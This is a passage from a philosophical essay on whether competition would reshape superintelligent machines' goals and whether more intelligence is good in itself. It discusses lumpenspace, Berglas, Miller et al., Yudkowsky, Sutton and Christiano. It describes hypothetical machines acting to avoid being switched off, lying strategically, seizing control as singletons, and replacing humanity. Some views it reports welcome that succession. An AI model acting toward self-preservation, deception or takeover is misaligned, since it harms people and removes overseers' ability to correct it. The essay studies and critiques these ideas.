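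For example, the paperclip machine's goal module might count the clips in each plan that the planning software submits. Suppose training strengthens whichever planners get their plans accepted. Training could then favor a planner that tends to propose buying more computing power and lists a trillion clips as the eventual result of every purchase. The module's goal would still be paperclips, but it would approve every plan, and the factory would fill up with computers.

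Defenders of orthogonality can accept most of this. They can say that early machines may well lose their first goals, become smarter, and only later settle on a goal they can protect. The suggestion also doesn't imply that the planners will want intelligence. They might instead want whatever helped them in training, such as plans that are easy to describe.

### Selection between machines

Competition might change machines' goals even if no machine decided to change its own. Berglas makes an early version of this argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which is left by a random error with only the goal of existing. It no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so over time it becomes better at surviving than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil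 on its point, because the pencil may stay up for a long time but won't stand up again by itself once it falls.

The comparison assumes that nothing keeps the pencil upright. A machine could protect its goal by storing three copies and going by the majority. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption before the next check, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about three in a million, and more copies would lower it further. But this protects only a goal stored in one place, and a trained neural network may not have a goal stored that way.

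Berglas also says that every agent's only real goal is to exist, and that an apple tree makes apples only because its genes benefit. But the tree doesn't aim at anything, and a thing can survive because of what it does without aiming to survive.

On 30 April 2026, lumpenspace published a more ambitious version on LessWrong. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that competition will favour goals that work through intelligence itself, such as understanding more of the world and keeping options open. A machine with such a goal doesn't have to maintain a separate goal like making paperclips. In lumpenspace's view, maintaining a separate goal takes a lot of resources.

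Part of the extra work comes from ontology shifts, which are changes in the basic concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A young paperclip machine might describe the world in terms of wire, boxes and desks. Later it might use quantum fields, whose equations don't specify which regions are paperclips. The machine has to work out whether to count a clip too small to hold paper, or one that lasts for a second. It then has to keep translating between its best physics and its old goal. This is easy at the human scale, and lumpenspace grants that people know paperclips well enough to order them online. He thinks the translation would start to matter in a contest for the resources of the universe, where a rival could work directly with the things physics describes.

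The machine would also have to turn down changes that made its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without this burden.

Readers disagreed about how much an ontology shift affects a goal. One pointed out that physics students learn quantum mechanics without changing their taste in art or losing interest in sex. Another replied that some shifts go deeper, as when a person stops believing in God. Both seem right, because a shift threatens a goal when the goal depends on the concept that changes. A monk's goals would be threatened more by losing belief in God than by learning quantum mechanics. The goal of making paperclips is probably more like the students' tastes, since a machine that learned better physics would understand paperclips better and still believe they exist.

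A rival that seeks intelligence may also have to revise its idea of what counts as more intelligence whenever it discovers a new kind of problem. A simple goal may even be an advantage, because it should be easier to check that a successor still values paperclips than that it still values depth of understanding. A paperclip maker could therefore upgrade itself with less risk that its successor will have a different goal, which is Salib's worry.

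A narrow goal can also save computation. *Orthogonality is expensive* notes that a system built around one reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward. A general-purpose mind may therefore sometimes need more computation. Nobody has measured how much extra computation a superintelligence would need to keep a paperclip goal, and it isn't certain that it would need any.

### What a small handicap does

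Suppose two machines start with equal resources and reinvest everything. One grows by a rate $g$ each period. The other spends some of its resources on maintaining its goal, which lowers its growth rate by $c$. After $t$ periods, the slower machine's resources, as a fraction of its rival's, are

$$\left(\frac{1+g-c}{1+g}\right)^{t}$$

If one machine grows by 10 percent per period and its rival by 9 percent, the slower machine has 40 percent of the faster one's resources after 100 periods. If the slower machine grows by 9.9 percent, it has 91 percent. The table also includes a longer contest and a resource drain that doesn't grow with the machine.

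| Cost of keeping the goal | Share of rival's resources after 100 periods | After 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the machine postpones all spending on the goal | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Growth of 9.9 percent instead of 10 | 91 percent | 40 percent |
| Growth of 9 percent instead of 10 | 40 percent | 0.01 percent |
| A fixed amount each period, equal to 1 percent of the machine's starting resources | 90 percent | 90 percent |

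The machine with the fixed overhead also grows by 9 percent in the first period. As it grows, the same overhead takes up a smaller share of its resources, so it falls a tenth behind and then keeps pace. The overhead may be fixed like this if the machine translates "paperclip" into new physics only once after each discovery. If every decision requires its own translation, the overhead grows with the machine, and losing even a tenth of a percentage point of growth per period eventually puts it seriously behind.

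The selection argument therefore depends on how large the paperclip makers' disadvantage is and how long it lasts. To show that they lose, lumpenspace must show that this disadvantage keeps pace with growth and that the competition lasts long enough for the difference to build up.

A machine can also fall behind without disappearing. The machine that grows by 9 percent per period has over 5,500 times its original resources after 100 periods. It disappears only if its rival uses the larger share of resources to attack it, or if both need something that can't be shared.

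### Waiting, winning early, and ants

An obvious strategy for the paperclip machine, shown in the first row of the table, is to study science and collect computing power now and make the clips later. In the meantime, it could behave the same way as a machine that wants intelligence for its own sake. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace concedes this, but answers that competition also tests whether a machine's motives stay intact through reflection, changes of concept and surprises. Similarly, someone who plans to write a novel after a career in banking may find, thirty years later, that they no longer want to.

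But postponing can reduce this work too. A machine that won't make clips for a million years needn't decide today which quantum fields count as a clip. It can store and protect a sample and a description, then translate them once at the end, when it understands physics better. Until then, it only has to avoid choices that would make clips impossible.

The strategy has a different weakness. If the competition never ends, it may never be safe for the machine to start making paperclips. The machine would then be like Skyrms's agent that never stops gathering information. It would keep its goal but never make a paperclip. An outsider would predict nearly the same behaviour as under lumpenspace's conclusion, even though selection hasn't changed the machine's goal.

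A second objection is that one machine may win outright before small disadvantages add up, and become a singleton, a single agent in control with no serious rivals. In Christiano's toy race, a 5 percent handicap barely changed the odds of winning. A singleton that wants paperclips could then be inefficient without being displaced. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström also think the orthogonality thesis applies in full to an agent far more powerful than everything around it.

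Lumpenspace calls this objection the real crux. He replies that ruling the universe would be a very hard problem. The winner would have to keep thinking in order to repair itself, watch for new threats and keep its own descendants in line. In the discussion of the essay, the defence also compared the winner to the Roman and British empires, which dominated their worlds for a time and later declined.

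The reply shows that a singleton would need to *stay* intelligent, which a paperclip maker would readily accept, but not that it would start wanting intelligence instead of paperclips. Empires are also a doubtful comparison, since they had to hand power to new people in every generation, while a machine might copy itself exactly. lumpenspace can answer that real neural networks are messy physical systems and may drift in ways that a tidy utility function wouldn't. That is a fair reason to doubt that any goal would last forever, including the goal of becoming more intelligent.

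He also finds it contradictory that a machine could be thoughtful enough to conquer its rivals yet never notice that its goal is an accident of training. One reader answered that it would notice and not care. Very few people love their children less after learning that this love is a product of evolution.

The third objection, from a reader, is that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence because they fit their surroundings well. Software could copy itself faster than any insect and steal useful tricks from competitors, so a world of machines might favour huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs over a few brilliant ones. This is possible in the growth model. After 100 periods, a simple copier that grows by 20 percent a period will have about 6,000 times the resources of a clever machine that grows by 10 percent a period, assuming that nothing runs out.

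In reply, lumpenspace said that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change their environment faster than the ants could adapt. This has some force, but people have struggled to get rid of ants even when they tried, as in a long American campaign against imported fire ants that failed. The reply also narrows the claim that selection favours intelligence among the agents that persist. Ants persist, so to exclude them, lumpenspace has to restrict the claim to agents that compete for overall control.

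Others in the discussion argued more generally that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that doesn't gain at least as much as it uses. Defenders answered that intelligence does gain more, since humans control far more energy than any other animal, and that a successful alliance would probably include both clever and simple members. But the objection is still a problem for a machine that wants intelligence as an *end*. The forecaster in the wire factory spent 500 clips on an upgrade worth 450, and a rival that chose only profitable upgrades would have ended up ahead. Such competition favours a machine that seeks intelligence exactly as far as the gains exceed the resources used, whether it does so for the sake of paperclips or anything else.

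### Evidence that would count against the selection argument

To his credit, lumpenspace lists findings that would change his mind:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major ontology shifts.
- Machines that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with, without drifting towards a general interest in more options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
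- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a simple goal before competition can affect it.

He says the last of these would make his view "much less comforting", even if he were right about the long run. It is also useless as a test, because by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to act.

The first is difficult to apply to current systems. A trained model may never have had its training target as its goal. If its behaviour then departs from the target, the cause might be an ontology shift, or the model might have had a different goal from the start. To tell which, experimenters would have to find out what the model was pursuing both before and after it learned the new concepts.

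The third is the easiest to test. Experimenters could put different programs in a simulated economy, give them equal resources, and charge them for computation. But they would need to include both a paperclip maker that is good at postponing production and one that starts making paperclips immediately. If only the impatient one lost, the result would suggest that patience is an advantage, rather than having intelligence as a final goal.

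The list also leaves out a likely result: goals change without moving towards intelligence. For example, a model might start out trying to give correct answers and end up trying to please whoever is asking. That would count equally against the idea that arbitrary goals survive and against lumpenspace's prediction about what replaces them, and it would fit Taylor's oblique view better. The evidence lumpenspace takes from people doesn't rule out this result either. He notes that old drives for status and exploration have led to rockets, category theory and people ruining their lives over chess. This shows that drives can take surprising new forms, but people who ruin their lives over chess get better at little else, and most countries spend less than a twentieth of their income on research.

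### Changing a goal to win trust

Competition can also give a machine a reason to change its own goal. Bostrom mentions promise-keeping as an example, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea much further in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their example, a paperclip machine is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change is real.

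Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine that keeps its goal has a 90 percent chance of being switched off and otherwise makes 1,000 paperclips, so it expects to make 100. If it changes its goal, the programmers leave it running and it makes 400, so the change is worthwhile by its old goal. In the story, the machine later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It searches its own code for a hidden program that its earlier self might have planted to restore its old goal.

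Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The last condition explains why the theorem on realistic agents doesn't rule this out. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, so in their model nobody can reward it for changing.

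Becoming completely honest isn't always the best change. Suppose the machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only take the crops. If the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker who hears no announcement knows that the castle is weak and destroys it. The machine therefore loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, nobody believes its announcements, and it always loses the crops. If the castle is worth 100 and the crops are worth 10, the honest machine loses 50 on average and the one that can lie loses 10.

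A machine might also change its goals in stranger ways. It might adopt a visible hatred of giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries to blackmail it. If its original goal is to make paperclips, it might adopt a horror of green ones, so that future enemies make green paperclips to hurt it. Those paperclips would count as much as any others toward the original goal.

A series of goal changes can leave a machine with a goal it would never have agreed to adopt at the start. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights clips and tacks equally, at half each. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves tacks, hates clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 100 clips and 100 tacks, worth 100 by their shared goal. Surrender would yield 300 tacks and no clips, worth 150, so they surrender. The former paperclip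 maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

The machine could have prevented this by including a rule in its first change against any later change that was worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maker would have trusted it less, because the rule would let it drop thumbtacks whenever that led to more clips. The machine can gain more trust only by giving up more of the protection for its original goal.

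How much of its goal a machine gives up depends on the competition. With a few powerful neighbours, it might give up part. Miller and colleagues think it would give up almost all of it in a "hyper-competitive" environment, where many machines with the same technology compete for what they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and nobody coordinates to limit the contest. They imagine machines that meet in pairs every day and cooperate only if each can see that the other's utility function favours cooperation. Let $p$ be the share of a machine's utility function devoted to influencing others in such ways. If a higher $p$ always brings more resources, a machine with $p = 0.5$ loses to one with 0.6, which loses to one with 0.7, and so on until $p$ is close to 1. The survivors may end up with nearly the same goal, even if their original goals were different.

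They treat this as a counterexample to one version of the orthogonality thesis, that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in *every* environment. It doesn't affect the claim that each combination is possible in *some* environment, such as one with no rivals.

The machines might avoid the outcome by agreeing on a maximum for $p$. They can partly see each other's goals, so they could catch some cheats, but a machine might reveal its extra loyalty only to the neighbour it wanted to impress.

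Selection in this model is at least as harsh as in lumpenspace's, but it favours machines that others can trust or are afraid to antagonise. These machines need intelligence to survive, but wanting it for its own sake would take up part of their utility function, just as wanting paperclips would. A machine that used that part to value its allies' goals instead would be a more attractive partner.

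## Whether more intelligence is good in itself

Competition might leave the universe to very intelligent machines. Whether that would be good is a separate question, and people who think it would be good give different reasons.

Some say intelligence is good because of its effects, such as cures for diseases. I. J. Good argued this way when he wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon did too, and they expect enormous benefits from an intelligence explosion if people control it. On this view, intelligence that brings mostly harm is bad.

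Others think intelligence is good in itself, so a world with more of it is better in at least one respect. Land goes further and counts every struggle towards more intelligence as good.

A third claim is that intelligence is good because it is the source of new kinds of value. In the discussion of his 2026 essay, lumpenspace wrote that a universe organised around paperclips is worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", while one organised around growing intelligence, complexity and agency is "the only process we know that can generate new value".

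The claim that intelligence is good in itself is the hardest to test, because intelligence usually comes with other things we like. A brilliant doctor may also save lives, enjoy the work and be good company. To judge whether the doctor's intelligence has value in itself, we have to imagine it without those other things.

### Knowledge and achievement

Perfectionism is the ethical theory closest to the claim that more intelligence is good in itself. Perfectionists think that some things make a life better whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) counts Plato, Aristotle, Marx and Nietzsche as perfectionists. Its typical examples of such goods are knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and success at difficult goals. Thomas Hurka (2024) defends knowledge and achievement as goods of this kind.

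Both usually require intelligence, but they are things people do with it. A superb planning program that has never been run has achieved nothing. Hurka also thinks that reaching a goal counts as an achievement only if the person's competence helps explain their success, so luck alone isn't enough. In his theory, then, intelligence is part of a larger good, which is a weaker claim than saying it is good by itself.

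In his book *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka measured the worth of beliefs and aims by their form rather than their content. A belief or aim is worth more if it extends over more space, time and objects, and if it organises many others beneath it. This explains why knowing a law of physics is better than knowing a phone number. But the paperclip machine also scores very well on this measure, because its aim covers galaxies and millions of years, and every mine and chip factory serves that aim.

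Hurka doesn't have to admire the result, because he doesn't think achievement is the only good. A review of his later book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists his five best things as pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. The machine gains one or two of these but deprives everyone else of all five.

Many perfectionists also base their list on human nature. They hold that reasoning well is good for people because people are essentially rational. This argument gives no direct reason to value a machine's reasoning. We could extend it to say that anything does well by exercising the capacities typical of its kind, but then a paperclip machine would do well by making paperclips.

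Other versions apply more easily to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), some people think great works of art and science have value beyond their effects on human lives. Some perfectionists also give extra weight to the greatest achievements, so that a life with twice as much perfection has more than twice the value.

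This extra weight would strongly favor a superintelligence. Suppose we square each being's level of perfection before adding up the total. A machine at level 100 then counts for as much as a hundred people at level 10, whereas without the squaring it would count for only ten. Raising the machine by one level adds 201 to the total, and raising a person by one level adds 21. If both improvements take the same resources, every spare resource should go to the machine. Perfectionists devised the weighting with people like Socrates and Goethe in mind, and many would add a rule against sacrificing some people for the excellence of others. But people's protection would then come from that rule, which has to be justified by something other than the value of excellence.

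### Intelligence alone, and intelligence with suffering

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that we judge whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing alone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other like a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist.

We can apply his method to intelligence by comparing two universes. The first contains only an unconscious computer, which proves harder and harder theorems that nobody reads. It would be able to run a hospital or win a war, but its universe has neither. The second contains only a rock of the same size. Is the first universe better?

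Some people will say the computer is good in itself, but many will see nothing in it worth having. Moore thought that knowledge has little or no value on its own, though he considered it an essential part of some of the best things. If people disagree about the computer, his method can't do much to settle the matter. He thought we recognise basic moral truths by direct insight and don't infer them from other facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*.

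A low score on this test also doesn't show that intelligence adds little value when combined with other things. Moore believed that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts, so intelligence might be worthless in an empty universe and still add a great deal to a life that contains joy and friendship.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society richer and more technologically advanced than any today, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on Earth, but in which nobody is conscious. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children. This society contains a huge amount of good if intelligence is good in itself, but it is worth no more than the rock if nothing is good unless somebody experiences it.

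Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, had described a similar case, a machine that makes genuine discoveries with no one to enjoy them. He thought a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist, but he admitted he didn't know whether such a machine is possible. Very high intelligence may always bring consciousness. Bostrom's society could then never exist, but this wouldn't support the claim that intelligence is good in itself, because the consciousness might be what we value.

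Two worlds could have equally intelligent minds that discover the same theorems and build the same machines, but differ in whether the millions of programs that do routine work learn from their mistakes through pain or through painless error signals. Researchers who study the risk of suffering on a vast scale have suggested that a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to steer them and it didn't care about their suffering.

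If only intelligence mattered, these worlds would be equally good, which is very hard to believe. But intelligence could still be one good among several, and to test that we have to hold welfare fixed instead. Imagine two populations that are equally happy and live equally long. One understands what stars are, and the other thinks they are lamps. Many people would prefer the first, and Hurka could say that its knowledge is the reason.

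If both knowledge and happiness count, we need to know how they combine. The simplest answer is to add them. Hurka (2019) points out a difficulty with this. If we just add, sufficiently impressive knowledge might make up for a complete lack of pleasure. Write $K$ for the value of what a being knows and $P$ for the value of what it feels. Compare two rules:

$$V = K + P \qquad\qquad V = K \times P$$

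A mind with $K = 1{,}000$ and $P = 0$ is worth 1,000 by the first rule and nothing by the second. By the first rule, even a mind in terrible pain, at $P = -500$, would still be worth 500. The second rule has a different problem when $P$ is negative, because everything a suffering mind learns then lowers its value. The choice of rule rarely matters much for ordinary people, since nobody knows a thousand times as much as everyone else, but it could determine whether a superintelligence counts as good.

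### The argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky's essay relies on something like the multiplying rule. He says the full defence would take most of his earlier posts, but the outline is this:

1. A future worth having needs many things at once, including conscious beings, enjoyment, variety, and contact with a reality outside the mind.
2. Losing just one of several of these would leave almost nothing of value.
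3. People have the values that favour these things because of the particular way they evolved, and most possible minds don't share them.
4. Valuable things come about because some agent that values them works to create them.
5. So a future that doesn't inherit human values reliably and in detail will contain almost nothing of worth.

For the second step, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the *feelings* of making a discovery and falling in love, and has them constantly without ever discovering or loving anything.

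People who think that goods add up should expect a slightly wrong future to be slightly worse than an ideal one, but people who think each good needs the others should expect a disaster. Suppose a future has ten features that matter, each at 90 percent of its ideal level. Their average is 90 percent, but their product, which fits the second view, is about 35 percent. If one feature is missing and the others are perfect, the average is still 90 percent but the product is zero.

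Not everyone will accept Yudkowsky's examples. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would consider the endlessly repeated experience an excellent outcome. His argument depends on readers finding it dull, and most probably do, but they could find it dull without thinking it worthless.

The third step is a reply to people who expect any clever mind to value variety. A machine whose goal is to get the best results will explore only while exploring is likely to improve them. After that, it will repeatedly use the best option it has found. Yudkowsky says that the human taste for novelty as an end in itself is a quirk of how we evolved, and that a machine can do without it.

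The fourth step is too strong. Evolution has no values, yet it produced animals that have friends. Yudkowsky himself calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous" because it created us. The step is more defensible as a claim about odds. A powerful agent that doesn't care about friendship will use the available matter for something else, and any friendships that survive will be a lucky side effect.

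Critics have also wondered whether the argument proves too much. No two people have exactly the same values, so if small differences are fatal, my neighbour's ideal future might be as worthless to me as a universe of paperclips. Yudkowsky can reply that only some losses are fatal and that people share the important values, but that is partly an empirical claim about people and needs its own evidence.

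Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he can't imagine and whose life stories he couldn't follow, so he isn't arguing for keeping the universe human. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right, but that this will happen only if someone who likes that sort of future brings it about. Liking it is itself one of our values, and a paperclip machine wouldn't share it.

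### Human values and value as such

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace calls this the objection he takes most seriously, but he thinks it mixes up three ideas: that human values are fragile, that value itself is fragile, and that intelligence and the formation of values are independent. He grants much of the first, because if "value" means the exact continuation of twenty-first-century human morality, it could easily be lost. He rejects the third and doubts the second. If value means richer thought, agency, understanding and beauty, he sees no reason to believe that only the human brain can steer towards it.

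He adds that none of this is an excuse to stop trying to influence the outcome. He objects to people treating the end of human dominance as the end of everything worthwhile.

The distinction is useful, but Yudkowsky already allows for it, since he welcomes those unimaginable beings. He and lumpenspace disagree about how such beings would come to exist. Yudkowsky expects them only if human values shape the process, whereas lumpenspace expects intelligence to produce things of value along the way.

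His selection argument doesn't support that expectation by itself, because it gives no reason to think that the surviving machines will make anything beautiful or enjoy being alive. His list of possible meanings of value also leaves out enjoyment, so it wouldn't distinguish Bostrom's unconscious society from a conscious one. Words like "richer" and "beauty" also need a standard. If the standard is ours, Yudkowsky is right that something has to carry it into the future, and if it is somebody else's, we would need a reason to care about it.

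The claim that intelligence is good because it creates new kinds of value has a similar problem, though it has some merit. Enjoying a fugue or a proof became possible only when minds could follow one. A far more intelligent mind might find goods as far beyond music as music is beyond a mouse.

But greater intelligence might also lead to new kinds of misery. People can dread a diagnosis or lie awake over a wasted career, which a dog can't do. They have also used their intelligence to invent factory farms as well as string quartets. So being a source of new value is a reason to want intelligence only if we expect the good discoveries to outweigh the bad ones. This argument is therefore a version of the first claim, that intelligence is good for what it brings, with more ambitious ideas about what it might bring.

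Intelligence is not obviously the only known source of value. Animals could feel pleasure and affection long before any of them could reason much.

### Whose intelligence?

Two readers argued in the comments on lumpenspace's essay about whether it matters who becomes more intelligent. One, who had read Land's posts, agreed that people should become much more intelligent but denied that an intelligence explosion was likely to be good. This reader wrote that raising human intelligence is good "because it's in the context of human souls".

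The other reader, who was more sympathetic to Land, thought that "intelligence is good" was closer to the truth than "human intelligence is good". This reader cared about people more than other animals largely because people think better, and thought that if dogs were as smart as people, they might deserve to be valued as much.

The dog example doesn't show whether we are responding to intelligence itself or to what comes with it. Most of us would be ashamed to keep a dog on a lead if it could discuss Tolstoy, but a dog that clever would presumably also have plans, fears, friendships and a sense of its own future. Cases that separate intelligence from these other traits suggest that intelligence isn't what makes a being matter. A chess program plays chess far better than any dog, but nobody thinks we should save the program first. People also don't usually think that a newborn baby matters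 less than a clever adult pig.

You can also care about an intelligent being without wanting more intelligence to exist. If my dog became as smart as I am, I would owe it a great deal, but it wouldn't follow that I should make other dogs smarter, much less approve of whatever the smart dogs decided to do.

The critic then asked whether the other reader could imagine a being that became less valuable as it grew smarter, even if it went on growing forever. The other reader suggested an AI that tortured people, or perhaps one that killed all the aliens and held back as much of the universe as it could. So the claim was only that more intelligence is better if everything else is equal. This is much more plausible than Land's view, but it is little help in judging an actual explosion, because nothing else would stay equal.

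The appeal to human souls also has problems. It would presumably be terrible if a brutal dictator became ten times as intelligent, even though he is human, whereas we might be delighted if kind aliens did. So the critic seems to need a condition about values more than one about species, and something like it appeared in later comments. On the critic's view, people who reflected for a long time in a healthy way would want a future without torture or killing, in which many minds grew freely and sought each other out for love and play. These wishes come from our particular history, so other minds needn't share them, but the critic saw nothing wrong with keeping them.

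The other reader wasn't confident that people would reach those conclusions. This reader guessed that humans probably wouldn't rule out all killing after enough reflection, but found the hope for freely growing minds somewhat more plausible. The two also disagreed about whether a value loses authority if other minds don't share it. The reader sympathetic to Land gave more weight to values that apply widely. The critic asked why a wish to be universal should persuade anyone who doesn't have that wish, and the discussion ended without a good answer. But the critic's position has a similar gap, because a value may still be bad even if the people who hold it approve of it on reflection.

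### Welcoming the successors

Some people are happy for machines to replace humans, and their reasons often mix the three claims. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues from four premises: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AIs or to people enhanced by them.

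All four premises are predictions, so they can't show that the change would be good. Sutton himself says it could turn out well or badly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical response, welcomes his wish to choose among these futures but rejects the assumption that people will never manage to coordinate.

Sutton gives separate reasons for celebrating. People have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, and he thinks succeeding would be a great achievement for science. He also describes the change as one of four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, planets gave rise to life, and living things now create designed ones. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but designers will understand what they make and can improve it. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this, and that we can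 choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring.

A later stage isn't better just because it is later. Many planets will end as cinders, and nobody considers that progress. The comparison with offspring doesn't show that a later stage is better either. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say in what happens, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He also suggested that change should be voluntary, which is an important condition. A machine that starved people by covering their farmland with computers would violate it, no matter how intelligent it became.

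Daniel Faggella also sets a condition on succession. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast, he asks how we should define and create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy.

Paul Christiano offers a more exact test in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?". He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

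Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that unaligned AIs' use of the universe might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them. On that guess, the average unaligned AI is far from good enough to be our successor, though particular ones might be. He finds minds with a history like ours the most plausible candidates. If engineers could simulate a planet on which a civilisation evolved, its members might be good successors for the same reasons that we might be glad to leave the universe to decent aliens. He doesn't recommend this as a practical plan.

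Christiano also separates two questions that people who sympathise with AIs tend to merge: whether an AI can suffer, so that we ought to treat it well, and whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. A conscious machine could deserve kindness and still want something pointless or cruel. Christiano thinks that people who compare AIs to children should also compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies, maximising some strange goal derived from profit, and could be far better than any human at *seeming* lovable.

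*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is less pessimistic about such machines, and suggests that people think badly of them partly because they picture the paperclip maker, whose goals are alien or random. Real AIs might have more familiar goals, and they might be conscious. Some people reply that a machine future is worth less on average because humans are certainly conscious and machines may not be. But a machine with a 70 percent chance of being conscious, and twice a person's welfare if it is, has 40 percent more expected welfare than a person. We don't know whether any such figures are right, and a conscious machine might also suffer.

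### Weighing an explosion

For anyone who cares about welfare, then, whether to want an intelligence explosion depends on the chances of each outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would turn out in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Probability | Welfare | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines help people, who flourish | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines replace people and feel nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 100 |
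| Machines replace people, and many of the machines suffer | 0.1 | −200 | 100 |

Without an explosion, welfare would be 40 and intelligence 1. The expected welfare from an explosion is

$$0.5\times100+0.4\times0+0.1\times(-200)=30$$

so someone who values only welfare should oppose it. If better safety research changed the probabilities to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the expected welfare would be 60, and the same person should be in favour.

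The zero in the second row may be too high. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that unfeeling machines might spread across space and take the room that alien civilisations would have used. That would make them worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth but left the rest of the universe untouched.

Someone who values only intelligence can skip nearly all of this. For them, every outcome in the table scores 100, so the explosion is worth 100 whether the machines help people, replace them or torture them. They would still have to ask whether the explosion would stall, or whether the winning machine would one day stop improving itself and start making paperclips instead.

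Most people who admire intelligence presumably care about welfare too. If each point of intelligence is worth $\lambda$ points of welfare, then with the original probabilities the explosion is better when

$$30+100\lambda>40+\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when } \lambda>\tfrac{10}{99}\approx0.1$$

So even a fairly small weight on intelligence would change the decision in this example. That is a good reason to be careful about granting intelligence even some value in itself, because an explosion could produce so much of it.

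Whether an intelligence explosion is good also depends on the alternatives. The critic in the discussion under lumpenspace's essay would have preferred a world where people became more intelligent without building superhuman AI. Another participant answered that no such world is available, citing falling birth rates and hostility to selecting embryos. If that is wrong, the explosion has to be better than an alternative worth more than the 40 points in the example.

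Waiting may also be valuable. Christiano argues that even if we could build an unaligned AI that was *probably* a good successor, we should prefer an aligned one, because people could then take their time deciding what to do with the universe. This appeals to anyone who hopes to learn more about which futures are good. Someone who values intelligence alone has less reason to wait, because learning how the machines would treat others could not change their mind.

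## Whether an answer to one question supports an answer to the other

People often argue from what agents seek to what is good, or the other way round. David Hume questioned the first kind of argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly say how things ought to be. He thought they should explain this step, because he couldn't see how an "ought" could follow from statements that contain only "is".

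For example, "this drug stops pain" doesn't imply "you should take this drug". It does if we add that you should take whatever stops your pain, but that premise already contains a "should". (Logicians know some trick exceptions. Arthur Prior, a New Zealander, noted that if tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is valid, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do.)

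The is-ought gap is separate from Hume's claim that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, though people use both to defend the orthogonality thesis. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* describes one defence based on the gap, which holds that every "ought" rests on some assumption that the facts don't force a mind to accept, so a superintelligence could do without any "ought". The essay finds this argument stronger for a machine's final goal than for the way it pursues that goal. Even for the final goal, Hume's point shows only that a machine can be amoral without contradicting itself.

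Likewise, the fact that something would be good doesn't imply that anyone will pursue it. An argument from one answer to the other may still be sound, but it needs an extra premise and a defense of that premise.

### From what wins to what is good

Even if lumpenspace is right that machines whose goals work through intelligence will outcompete the rest, this "buys us no guarantee of human compatibility", as *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* warns. When a reader worried that AIs would put themselves before people, lumpenspace answered that he wasn't predicting peaceful coexistence.

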